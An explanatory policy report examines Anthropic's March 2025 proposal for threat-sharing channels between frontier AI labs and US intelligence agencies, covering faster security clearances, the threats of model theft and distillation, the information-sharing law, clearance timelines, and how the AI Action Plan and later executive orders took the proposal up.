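# Anthropic's proposal for classified communication channels between AI labs and US intelligence agencies

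## What Anthropic asked for in March 2025, and why

In March 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, recommended that the US government set up classified and unclassified channels for leading AI developers and US intelligence agencies to share information about threats. It also asked the government to speed up security clearances for people in the industry. The two requests take up a few lines of a ten-page letter, dated March 6, in which Anthropic (2025) advised the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) on AI policy. Most of the letter covers model testing, chip exports, electricity, federal purchasing of AI and economic statistics.

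On February 6, 2025, OSTP asked the public for ideas through a request for information, a formal notice that invites anyone to comment before the government settles a policy. The request followed Executive Order 14179, which President Trump signed on January 23, three days into his second term. The law firm Hogan Lovells gives the order's title as "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". The order allowed Trump's advisers 180 days to write an AI Action Plan, according to Pepper of the advertising trade association 4A's. The White House's *Public Comment Invited on Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) set the deadline for replies at March 15. OpenAI and Google also replied, as did trade bodies, research institutes and many private citizens.

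A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or xAI. The Intelligence Community is the 18 US agencies and offices that collect and analyse intelligence, including the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA). Threat intelligence is information about who is attacking or misusing systems, how they do it and what traces they leave. Some of it is classified, and the government shares classified information only with people who need it for their work and hold a security clearance, an official decision that they may receive such information up to a stated level. A classified channel is a way to share this information over approved systems or in approved rooms. A lab cannot use one unless its security staff have clearances, so the requests for channels and clearances belong together.

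### The eight security measures

The channels are the first of eight measures Anthropic listed under the heading "Dramatically improve the security of U.S. frontier labs". Anthropic wanted them to connect the labs with the Intelligence Community and to resemble Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs), through which firms in sectors such as finance and electricity trade warnings with each other and with the government. The channels would carry conventional cyber threat intelligence, along with anything industry or government observes of people using AI models maliciously, "especially by foreign actors". A lab may have much more malicious AI use to report than a bank or a power utility, because it can watch activity on its own service and may catch a hacking group using its model against somebody else.

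Anthropic did not name an agency to run the channels, propose requiring labs to report, or say whether labs would see each other's information. The comparison with ISACs is loose on that last point because ISACs mainly connect firms with each other, while Anthropic described channels between labs and intelligence agencies.

On its website, Anthropic shortened the request to "classified communication channels between AI labs and intelligence agencies", leaving out the unclassified channels. Anyone who has read only the web version will think the proposal was more secretive than it was. They will also miss the unclassified part, which is easier to build because much of the information that helps network defenders, such as the internet addresses an attacker is using, can often be shared without classification.

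The next measure is "systematic collaboration" between the companies and the intelligence agencies to monitor what adversaries' AI can do. Anthropic wanted to include the Five Eyes partners, the intelligence services of Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which work closely with those of the United States. This goes further than passing on warnings, since the labs would help the agencies judge foreign models. Elsewhere, the letter gives an example of what a lab could contribute. In Anthropic's tests, R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, answered most questions about making biological weapons, even when the questioner's malicious intent was plain.

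Anthropic also asked the government to make adversaries' AI development a top priority for intelligence collection and analysis, both to provide strategic warning and to support export controls. Agencies could do this without the labs, but the channels depend on it to some extent because agencies can share only what they have collected.

Anthropic's full request on clearances was to "expedite security clearances for industry professionals to aid collaboration." It did not specify a number of people, a clearance level or a deadline. It also did not mention clearances for companies, which are separate from clearances for their staff.

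The remaining four measures concern standards and incentives. Anthropic wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write security standards for the computer clusters that train and run AI, and further standards for confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted even during processing. It wanted federal procurement rules to reward companies for better security. It also wanted the Energy Department and the Director of National Intelligence to study what security highly autonomous models may eventually need.

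### The argument from theft

Anthropic's reasoning started from its expectation that "powerful AI" would arrive as soon as late 2026 or 2027 (the web summary has "early 2027"). It used the term for systems that match Nobel laureates in most disciplines and can work on their own for hours, days or weeks. It added that individual AI systems were already worth "high billions of dollars", so capable thieves had reason to steal them.

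The step Anthropic called the most critical concerns export controls. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China to slow the training of powerful models there. Training takes an enormous amount of chip time and produces weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, so a thief would get the product of the restricted chips without having the chips. Anthropic concluded that the theft of even one frontier model "could significantly harm the entire export control regime".

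That claim is fair as worded, but easy to overstate. A stolen model still needs chips to run, and a lot of them to serve many users. Anthropic relied on this fact one page earlier, when it urged controls on Nvidia's H20 chip because the H20 is so good at generating text with existing models. So chip controls would limit a thief who had the weights, and the stolen model would become outdated as its developers built better ones. The theft would still be serious, because the thief could modify the model and build on it.

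After describing the danger of theft, Anthropic proposed a partnership between government and industry as the remedy. It did not explain how exchanging intelligence would make theft less likely. One unstated premise is that each side knows something the other does not. Helen Toner (2026), who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, stated this premise thirteen months later in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*. She told senators that the government has intelligence on adversaries and expertise on cyber operations and bioweapons, while companies know the patterns of misuse they have detected and what works against them.

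This supports sharing in general. The case for classified sharing also depends on two assumptions, that some of what the agencies know would help a lab's defenders but cannot be declassified in time, and that the defenders could act on it without revealing it. Both are plausible, but outsiders can hardly check the first because the evidence for it is secret.

### The record of thefts and misuse

The thefts Toner described to the senators are real, though none was of frontier model weights. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal communication channels and took information about how the company develops its technology. While working at Google in 2022 and 2023, Linwei Ding copied large volumes of confidential material, much of it about Google's own AI chips. Ding's conviction in January 2026 was the first on AI-related charges under the Economic Espionage Act. In April 2026 hackers stole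 four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading US labs. Toner thought stealing a model "non-trivial but possible", since the weights of a leading model probably fill several terabytes. As of February 2026, Google had seen no direct attacks on frontier models by advanced hacking groups, according to SecurityBrief UK's *Google warns of AI model theft & state-backed misuse* (2026).

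The Ding case is the closest match to what a classified channel is for. Prosecutors accused the engineer of sharing the secrets with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). An intelligence agency may learn of an employee's foreign dealings before the employer does, but it would rarely disclose them in an open bulletin. However, nothing in Toner's account suggests that any agency knew about Ding in time. Toner did not identify the OpenAI intruder, so it is hard to say what warning could have helped OpenAI.

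Anthropic's proposed channels would have connected only frontier labs with the agencies. That would have left out Mercor, which is a supplier, and Fireworks, an AI infrastructure company that suffered two breaches in October 2026. Greig (2026) reported in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that the thieves took datasets and other AI-related data, and that investigators blamed the first breach on a well-known, financially motivated criminal group. Unclassified warnings about such groups circulate widely.

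Misuse of models by foreign states is better documented than theft of them. Google Cloud described attackers from North Korea and Iran who had moved from occasionally using AI in their deceptions to treating it as a working tool that can devise deceptions and keep up complex exchanges. In 2025, Anthropic concluded with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group had manipulated its coding tool, Claude Code, in an attempt to break into roughly thirty targets (Sarah A, *The AI in APT*). In these cases the labs had their own evidence and made it public, and a company needs no clearance to tell the government what it has seen on its own service. A classified channel could help the government reply, since an agency might recognise the attackers and be able to tell the lab what else they were after.

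### Distillation

The largest campaign against US labs on the public record used distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Labs routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. A competitor can distill somebody else's model by opening accounts, sending huge numbers of questions and keeping the answers. This breaks the provider's terms of use, but it involves no break-in or theft of the weights. In early 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all reported such campaigns. Toner noted that Anthropic gave the most detailed account, reporting that three Chinese firms had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its models. In April Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP, promised in a memo that the administration would alert US companies to the threat, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale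 espionage to steal US AI technology*.

On September 8, 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint advisory accusing six companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, of extracting billions of tokens (the word fragments models read and write) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. The agencies wrote that distillation was the core of these companies' strategy and "not merely a supplement", as quoted in CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the companies used fraudulent and pooled accounts and a grey market of resellers that hides who is sending the requests, and they were prepared enough that MiniMax redirected its traffic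 to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

Some parts of the accusation are better supported than others. The agencies said the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns, but SecureWorld found no direct evidence in the advisory that the state directed them. According to SecureWorld's summary, DeepSeek also used Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 to train R1 and V3. This can only be true of later versions of R1 and V3, because both US models came out months after the originals. The agencies called distillation "core", a much stronger claim than Toner's. In April, Toner thought distillation was unlikely to be the main reason Chinese developers keep pace and said its contribution was unclear from public information.

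The episode both supports and weakens Anthropic's argument. In an announcement carried by Intelligence Community News as *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*, the NSA said that distillation spares Chinese firms much of the cost of computing power and basic research. That is part of the harm Anthropic expected from stolen weights, so the worry about export controls was sound. But the firms gained this advantage through ordinary access, and the labs had found and described the practice months before the agencies published anything.

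The agencies marked the advisory TLP:CLEAR, a label that lets recipients share a document freely, and two days later the water utilities' information-sharing centre had posted it in WaterISAC's *Joint Advisory* (2026). MeriTalk reported that the agencies urged frontier labs, among other steps, to support wider intelligence sharing across model providers, cloud platforms and the services that resell access to models. Labs can compare suspicious accounts without clearances, and Toner had heard that the obstacle was their lawyers' fear of antitrust liability. A classified channel would have a narrower use. Toner wanted the FBI and the intelligence agencies to find out whether Chinese companies coordinate their distillation and whether Beijing helps them. The answers would probably come from sources the agencies protect, and a lab that had them early could prepare before a campaign started.

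### What the October 2024 memorandum had already ordered

Some of what Anthropic asked for in March 2025 was already government policy. The *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (NSM-25), issued in October 2024, committed the government to protecting US AI from foreign intelligence threats and, "as necessary", to giving appropriate assistance to bodies outside government (Biden, 2024). It gave White House staff and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence 90 days to review the country's intelligence priorities and recommend changes to improve how agencies identify threats to the AI sector. The public text contains no explicit order to brief AI developers.

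The White House's *FACT SHEET* (2024), issued the same day, is more definite. It describes the memorandum as directing agencies to give developers "timely cybersecurity and counterintelligence information" and as making rivals' operations against the US AI sector a top-tier collection priority. The explicit order may be in the memorandum's classified annex, or the fact sheet may have overstated a softer commitment, but the public documents don't show which.

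Anthropic praised the memorandum in the passage on federal procurement, but not in the one on lab security. Its requests went beyond the public text in three ways. Biden had mentioned faster clearances only as a way to fill AI jobs inside government, whereas Anthropic wanted them for company staff. The collection priority in the fact sheet covered operations against American AI companies, but Anthropic wanted the agencies to follow foreign AI development itself. Anthropic also wanted a standing channel for sharing information in both directions, while the public text promised only timely information from one side.

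NSM-25 was still in force when Anthropic sent its letter in March 2025, although the Institute for Law & AI had wondered after the 2024 election whether Trump would repeal it immediately. Trump rescinded it and its associated guidance on June 5, 2026, through the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) objected to "ideological mandates" and dependence on single vendors, but not to warning AI companies about spies. The new memorandum directed several agencies to form security partnerships with willing companies, which "may include" threat-intelligence sharing.

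## How classified sharing and faster clearances would work

### The ISAC model

ISACs date from 1998, when a presidential directive encouraged each critical industry to set one up. Banks, insurers and payment companies belong to FS-ISAC, the finance centre. The electricity centre, E-ISAC, is part of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which writes reliability standards for the power grid. A member that finds a malicious file sends the technical details to its centre. Analysts there check the details, leave out the member's name if it prefers, and pass them on so that other members can search their own networks.

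Government warnings, many of them FBI notices, enter the same stream. The FBI works with the intelligence agencies to declassify technical details and context for industry, according to the procedures in ODNI, DHS, DOD and DOJ's *Sharing of Cyber Threat Indicators and Defensive Measures by the Federal Government* (2016). Some of the programmes they describe may have changed or closed since then.

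Most of what ISACs exchange is unclassified, and the electricity industry handles the classified part through a separate Energy Department programme called CRISP. Utilities put sensors on their networks, and government analysts compare the traffic with what the intelligence agencies know about attackers. The analysts then write a classified report and a "tearline" version, which leaves out the classified details so that people without clearances can read it.

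A lab could use something like CRISP against people stealing its model weights, who have to move terabytes of data across its network. It would do little against misuse, because a hacking group that uses Claude to write malware sends encrypted requests like any other customer, and only the lab can see what is in them.

The Defense Department's programme for its contractors is closer to what Anthropic described. Participating companies and the department's Cyber Crime Center exchange threat information in near real time, at classified and unclassified levels. But the programme is meant to protect defence information on contractors' networks, and a lab's model weights are mostly a commercial asset.

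### From an agency to a lab

An agency that collects intelligence concerning an AI lab controls how that intelligence is shared. It can mark a report "originator controlled", which bars other agencies, such as the FBI, from passing it to a company without the originating agency's permission. ODNI, DHS, DOD and DOJ therefore advised officials to involve that agency early.

The originator then has to decide how much detail to release. Many defenders could find an attacker's internet address themselves, but only a handful of the attackers may know the date of a planned break-in. If a lab visibly prepared for that date, they would realize that someone was listening. Officials can remove such details and release the rest as a tearline, or keep the report classified and show it to someone with a clearance. U.S. Code's *Sharing of information by the Federal Government* already requires procedures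 for sharing classified threat indicators promptly with cleared people outside government, so a classified channel to the labs would not need a new statute.

An agency usually shares a classified report at a briefing in a government office or another approved room. The lab's head of security can read the report there but can't take it back to the lab, or tell the engineers who run the servers what it says unless they also have clearances and a need to know. Even an unexplained order to "block this supplier today" may reveal the secret. The head of security therefore has to agree with the agency on what the engineers may hear, or hide the real precaution among several routine ones.

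Anthropic avoided this problem in its work with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's nuclear weapons. In 2025 they developed a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into worrying and harmless ones. Anthropic says that NNSA gave it a list of warning signs written so that its technical staff were allowed to see it, and that the classifier was right 96% of the time in early tests. This worked because the signs of a dangerous nuclear question change slowly, so NNSA had time to prepare a version it could release, but there is much less time when a theft is under way.

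### From a lab to the government

Labs look for abuse by running classifiers on requests and watching for patterns, such as hundreds of new accounts that pay the same way and ask similar questions. Staff investigate suspicious cases and can close the accounts without anyone's permission. If a lab wants to tell the government about the abuse, its main legal protection is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, usually called CISA 2015, which shares its acronym with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.

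The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 allows, but does not require, a company to share a "cyber threat indicator" with the government or other companies for cybersecurity purposes, even if other laws would forbid it. The company must first remove personal information that isn't directly connected to the threat. In return, it is protected from lawsuits and antitrust claims, and the information is exempt from public disclosure, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026).

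It is less clear whether a report of model misuse counts as a cyber threat indicator. Lawfare notes that the Act's definitions deliberately limit the information it covers, and the Congressional Research Service found that the Act does not specifically address AI. Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024), an indicator describes things such as a method of defeating a security control or the harm from an incident. A cybersecurity threat is an action, on or through an information system, that may lead to an unauthorised effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a system or the data on it. An action that "solely involves" breaking a consumer term of service does not count as a threat.

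By that test, the Act probably covers a lab's report on the Chinese group that misused Claude Code to attack computer systems, but probably not a report on a user who asks for help making a pathogen. Anthropic wanted the channels to carry reports of malicious use of models in general, so part of its proposal seems to fall outside the Act.

Distillation is somewhere in between. It breaks the labs' terms of use, but the exclusion covers only consumer terms, and many of the accounts may be on business terms. The false identities and the effort to get round access restrictions also make it more than a simple breach of terms. Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, whose member companies share threat intelligence. He thinks the existing definitions could cover much of what is needed for AI, but would still like Congress to add distillation attacks, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing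 law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). A clear definition would also help with the antitrust worry Toner had heard from labs, since the Act's antitrust protection covers only the sharing it authorises.

When a report falls outside the Act, the lab has to check other laws. The Stored Communications Act, for example, restricts when some online services may volunteer the contents of customers' messages to the government, with an exception for emergencies that threaten death or serious injury. How it applies to conversations with an AI model is unsettled. A lab can avoid most of these legal questions by describing what an attacker did without handing over the messages.

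The Act's protection from lawsuits generally depends on using the process that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) runs, so a lab that went straight to the NSA could lose some of that protection. The agency that receives the information has to pass it on quickly to other departments, including Defense, which the NSA is part of. DHS also runs an automated system that sends indicators directly between computers, which suits lists of malicious websites much better than an account of how someone used prompts to get a model to help with a break-in.

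A lab that shares a cyber threat indicator may receive nothing in return, since sharing gives it no right to similar information under the U.S. Code's *Sharing of cyber threat indicators and defensive measures with the Federal Government*. Egan, Michaels and Withers warned in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that labs' voluntary sharing already faces hurdles and will probably be insufficient as labs come to have more to lose from openness. A channel that regularly sent back useful information would give labs a reason to keep reporting.

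### The 2015 Act's expiry dates

Congress has repeatedly passed short extensions of CISA 2015 since the law's ten-year term ended. The law lapsed on September 30, 2025, and a bill to reopen the government revived it on November 12, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through January 2026*. That extension ran out on January 30, 2026, and Congress passed the next one a few days later, in early February according to Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026*. In September, another funding law moved the expiry to December 11, 2026.

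That date still stood on November 30, when Congress had not passed a new stopgap funding bill, according to *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026). Senator Mike Rounds expected the stopgap to last until February or March. The Act's recent extensions all came in funding bills, so another short extension is plausible, but Congress would have to write it into the bill.

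A long renewal looks harder. The House's annual defence bill would extend the Act by ten years, but the Senate's version would not, according to *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, wants a ban on government pressure on social media companies over speech before he will support a long renewal. The Trump administration wants a straightforward extension.

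If the Act lapses, an agency can still brief a cleared employee because separate rules govern classified information. But companies would lose the Act's protections, and according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015's Lapse?*, the risk would increase most for sharing between companies. Daniel had not seen "too much change" among companies that already share. He thought the uncertainty may have discouraged companies new to sharing, and a sharing body for AI labs would consist largely of such companies.

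### Who can get a clearance

People can't apply for a security clearance on their own. A government agency or a cleared contractor, meaning a company already approved to handle classified information, must sponsor them and show that their job requires access. A private company usually needs a facility clearance before its employees can get their own clearances. An agency or cleared contractor must sponsor the company too, normally because of a contract that involves classified work. The company's top managers also need clearances, and the company needs approved storage if it wants to keep classified material on its premises.

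Labs that do classified work for the government can get clearances this way, but a lab without such work needs a special programme. DHS has long sponsored clearances for people at critical-infrastructure companies who need threat briefings but have no classified contract. They read the material at government sites. Under another DHS programme, a company that signed a research agreement to exchange cyber threat information could make its staff eligible for clearances, according to ODNI, DHS, DOD and DOJ. These two programmes are the closest precedents for Anthropic's request, and they require much less of a company than a facility clearance does.

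The applicant fills in a long questionnaire about past addresses, jobs, debts, drug use and foreign contacts, and gives fingerprints. Investigators check records and interview people who know the applicant. An adjudicator then uses the results to decide whether to grant the clearance. Automated checks continue for as long as the person holds it.

Some clearance rules will be awkward for labs, which hire researchers from all over the world. Only US citizens can hold a full clearance, though in rare cases others are given limited access. Naturalised citizens are eligible, but having parents or property abroad can lead to extra questions and delay. The people a lab gets cleared may therefore not be the ones who know its systems best.

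Foreign investment complicates the facility clearance. The government examines whether foreign owners could influence the company, and may ask for anything from a board resolution to a board of cleared Americans who act for the foreign owner. A small stake without a board seat is usually manageable. Several leading labs have taken investment from Gulf state funds, so they will probably face this review.

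### How long it takes, and what "expedite" could mean

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) does most of the government's background investigations. Its figures for April to June 2026, reported by ClearanceJobs, show that defence industry applicants waited an average of 243 days for a first Top Secret clearance and 197 for a first Secret clearance. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) gives shorter times for the government as a whole, but it excludes the slowest tenth of cases, so the two sets of figures are not comparable.

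| Measure | Secret level | Top Secret level |
|---|---|---|
| Industry applicants, all cases, April–June 2026 (ClearanceJobs) | 197 days | 243 days |
| Whole government, fastest 90%, January–March 2026 (Performance Accountability Council) | 85 days | 148 days |
| Target for the fastest 90% (Performance Accountability Council) | 40 days | 75 days |
| Preliminary decision to let someone start work, April–June 2026 (Performance Accountability Council) | 11 days | 24 days |

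These figures may be incomplete. GAO, Congress's auditor, found errors in the official statistics for 2024 and found that nobody was measuring some of the time spent in the opening phase. Access to the NSA's most sensitive material also requires another approval beyond a Top Secret clearance.

"Expediting" clearances could mean processing lab staff ahead of other applicants. A 2013 executive order had already directed DHS to speed up clearances for critical-infrastructure staff. But prioritizing some applicants delays others, and the government is short of cleared people too. Its cyber agency, CISA, had about 250 prospective hires waiting for clearance in September, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*.

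Faster clearances could also mean speeding up the process for everyone. *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that in June 2026 DCSA was using AI to make small decisions in background checks and pass them to a human. The gains had not reached industry applicants as a whole. That quarter, the average Top Secret case spent 97 days in investigation and then 126 waiting for a decision, so hiring more investigators would not shorten the longer delay.

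Interim clearances would help sooner, because DCSA can grant one once the first checks find no problems, although it doesn't give access to every kind of classified information. The preliminary decisions in the table rest on similar early checks, but they mostly let people start a job and don't by themselves give access to classified information. A lab can also hire someone who already has a clearance. Transferring a clearance between employers took about two days within the Defense Department, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026), though the new employer still needs a sponsor.

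The quickest option is a briefing for a single emergency. The FBI gives people at organizations that are known or likely victims temporary clearances to see specific information about a threat. Agencies can also share classified information with people who would not normally qualify to see it if there is an imminent threat to life or the homeland needs defending. It isn't clear that the theft of a model would meet that test.

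### A hypothetical warning

Suppose the NSA intercepts messages in which foreign intelligence officers discuss copying a lab's newest model weights. The officers have the password of an engineer at a company that maintains the lab's backup storage, and they plan to use it within three weeks. Very few people know that the officers have the password, so a careless warning would reveal to them that their messages were intercepted.

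At the first lab, the head of security has a Top Secret clearance and the further approval this material needs. The NSA allows the FBI to brief the lab, and the head of security reads the report in an FBI office the next day. The FBI and the head of security agree on instructions for the engineers to reset all outside contractors' passwords, restrict large transfers from backup storage and search the past month's logs. The stolen password stops working, and the foreign service sees only what looks like routine maintenance. This might take three or four days, most of it spent getting the NSA's permission.

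The second lab has no cleared staff. If it applied for a Top Secret clearance on the day of the interception and the case took the average time, the decision would come 243 days later, more than seven months after the planned theft. A Secret clearance would take 197 days and might not cover the report. Even a preliminary decision, which takes 24 days on average, would come too late, and the lab might need a sponsor for a facility clearance before the process could start.

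The FBI would not wait that long. It could request a temporary clearance for the lab's head of security, or get the NSA to approve a tearline with the same instruction to reset passwords. Federal policy favours unclassified reports when a threat has a specific target. If the NSA agreed to release the tearline, the second lab could reset its passwords almost as soon as the first.

If the second lab got only the tearline, it wouldn't have the evidence. Its head of security would have an unexplained request to reset passwords, probably among other warnings that week, and would find it hard to justify taking the backup system offline for days. The first lab's head of security has seen the messages and can ask the NSA how sure it is that the service has only one password.

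## How far US policy took the proposal up

Anthropic wrote its letter to advise the White House on what became *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), published on July 23. In the plan, the administration accepted the general idea that agencies should help AI developers defend themselves and should share threat information about AI. It did not propose a channel between the labs and the intelligence agencies or address clearances for lab staff. The government has since set up several other ways to exchange information with AI companies. Most cover software flaws or what new models can do, and few cover who is trying to steal a model.

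| What Anthropic asked for | AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Public record to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Classified and unclassified channels between labs and intelligence agencies | A sharing centre (AI-ISAC) for critical infrastructure; agencies to help developers protect themselves | AI-ISAC still in draft in February 2026; a group that shares software flaws; partnerships that "may include" threat intelligence |
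| Labs, agencies and the Five Eyes to monitor adversaries' AI together | Agencies to assess adversaries' models; no role for labs or the Five Eyes | Public advisory on Chinese distillation, September 2026 |
| Top intelligence priority for adversaries' AI | Agencies to "prioritize, collect, and distribute" such intelligence | Actual collection priorities are secret |
| Faster clearances for industry staff | Nothing | Nothing in Executive Order 14409 |
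| NIST security standards for AI clusters and confidential computing | Standards for high-security data centres; nothing on confidential computing | Voluntary guidance on securing model tests, October 2026 |
| Procurement rules that reward security; a study of security for highly autonomous models | Neither | Neither in Executive Order 14409 |

### The AI Action Plan

The passage closest to Anthropic's proposed channels is a single recommendation about protecting American AI from theft and attack. The White House wanted the Defense Department, DHS, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and "other appropriate members" of the Intelligence Community to work with leading developers to help them guard against hackers, insiders and other threats. CAISI is the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models.

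The White House recommendation involves AI labs and US intelligence agencies, as Anthropic's proposal did, and it covers cases like Linwei Ding's. But it does not say what the agencies should do. They could satisfy it by passing on intelligence, testing a lab's defences or just publishing advice.

The AI-ISAC sounds more like Anthropic's proposal because Anthropic had compared its channels to ISACs. But the White House wanted this centre to spread threat information "across U.S. critical infrastructure sectors", such as banks, hospitals and power companies. The government recognises 16 such sectors, and AI is not one of them, according to CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (2026). The labs could still join, but the Plan's wording doesn't promise them a place. A body serving so many organisations would also have to keep most of its warnings unclassified,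 so it would be very unlikely to carry an intelligence report about one engineer at one lab.

Besides the AI-ISAC, the White House recommended that federal agencies use existing channels to tell the private sector about AI vulnerabilities they know of, such as a way to corrupt a model's training data. A company can fix such a weakness without knowing who might exploit it.

Anthropic got more of what it proposed on intelligence collection. The White House wanted the government to prioritise intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects and share it among the intelligence agencies, the Energy Department, CAISI and White House staff. All the recipients are inside government. CAISI works closely with AI labs, but the agencies that collected the intelligence could still stop CAISI from passing it on to the labs.

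The proposed data centre standards had a different purpose from the ones Anthropic requested for the labs' own clusters. The White House wanted data centres that could safely handle military and intelligence data and withstand "the most determined and capable nation-state actors". A lab could apply the same standards to its own buildings, at considerable cost, but the Plan would not require it to.

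The word "clearance" does not appear in the Plan. The White House did recommend that federal agencies recruit leading AI researchers and lend specialists to one another. These measures would give the government more people who understand AI, but they would not help a lab's head of security get access to classified warnings.

### Anthropic's reaction and the question of influence

On the day the Plan came out, Anthropic wrote that many of its recommendations "reflect" the company's March submission, including those on faster energy permits, federal procurement and CAISI's model testing. It welcomed stronger "security coordination" in general terms but did not mention the channels, clearances or the AI-ISAC. It did say that it wanted the government to require labs to publish information about their safety testing, and it objected to the administration's decision to let Nvidia sell H20 chips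 to China. So Anthropic was either satisfied with what it got on threat sharing or cared less about it than about those two issues.

Similar wording is weak evidence that Anthropic influenced the security passages. The White House cited no public comments in the Plan, and the government was already working on these ideas before Anthropic sent its letter. Biden issued his memorandum in October 2024, and CISA (2025) released a playbook for sharing information about AI security threats in January 2025, seven weeks before the letter. The playbook set out voluntary procedures for companies, federal agencies and foreign partners in the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, CISA's existing partnership with industry. Anthropic didn't originate these ideas, though it may have strengthened the case for some of them.

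### The AI-ISAC

Six months after the Plan, the AI-ISAC did not yet exist. On February 3, 2026, Nick Andersen, CISA's head of cybersecurity, told reporters that a draft memo on setting it up was circulating among the agencies and that they had "a couple of different options" to consider, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) also reported that Andersen did not know when the work would be finished. It is unclear whether the administration has since approved the memo.

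By then the idea had moved somewhat closer to Anthropic's proposal. Cybersecurity Dive described a centre for the AI industry, where companies would probably exchange threat information and brief the government on their findings. Agencies could then warn businesses about new phishing methods, autonomous malware or flaws in AI models. Most of the information would therefore flow from the labs to other companies. Cybersecurity Dive did not mention agencies sending their own intelligence to the labs.

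Andersen explained the slow pace by saying that if the government designed the centre badly, the industry might feel it had to create "a separate, parallel group". A lab would then have to decide which body to tell first, and each would see only part of an attacker's activity.

### CAISI's work with the labs

CAISI made more visible progress. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) reported that CAISI, working with the UK AI Security Institute, had recently found security problems in both companies' systems. NIST linked this work to the Plan's task of protecting developers from hackers and other threats, but added that CAISI had been helping developers in this way for a year, so the work began before both the Plan and Anthropic's letter. The government told the labs about weaknesses in their own products, and the labs could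 describe the resulting fixes on their public blogs.

On May 5, 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. The companies may supply versions with weakened safeguards so evaluators can see what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. Government experts can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group on AI and national security. OpenAI and Anthropic had announced agreements with CAISI's predecessor in August 2024. CAISI has since renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

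The May agreements also support testing in classified environments, where evaluators could use secret questions, for example about weapons. The labs give the government access to their models, and the government returns findings that help the labs improve them. If some of the findings are classified, a lab will need cleared staff to read them in full, which gives the labs a second reason to want faster clearances, one that Anthropic did not mention in its request. But the findings are about the lab's own model, so the lab won't learn from them who is trying to steal it.

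### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, after postponing a nearly identical draft in late May (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). In the opening section, he promised to protect American intellectual property from "exploitation and theft by adversaries", but no later section creates a way to warn a lab about such a theft (Federal Register, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*).

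Section 2(d) gave the Treasury Department 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse", in consultation with the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director. AI companies and critical infrastructure operators can choose whether to join. The clearinghouse coordinates the search for software flaws so that participants don't duplicate each other's work. It also checks whether the flaws are real and helps decide which to fix first.

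By mid-July the White House had set up this group, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said it included developers of open-source models but did not name any. The group exists because models from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI can now find many software flaws, and officials fear that attackers will use the same ability against banks, hospitals and energy networks. Labs and infrastructure operators share the flaws they find and coordinate repairs with the government. The order does not make this information classified, although everyone involved has a strong reason to keep unrepaired flaws secret.

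A lab could also benefit, for example if another participant found a flaw in software the lab uses to store its model weights. But the clearinghouse would have no reason to handle a warning like the one in the hypothetical case, because a stolen password is not a software flaw.

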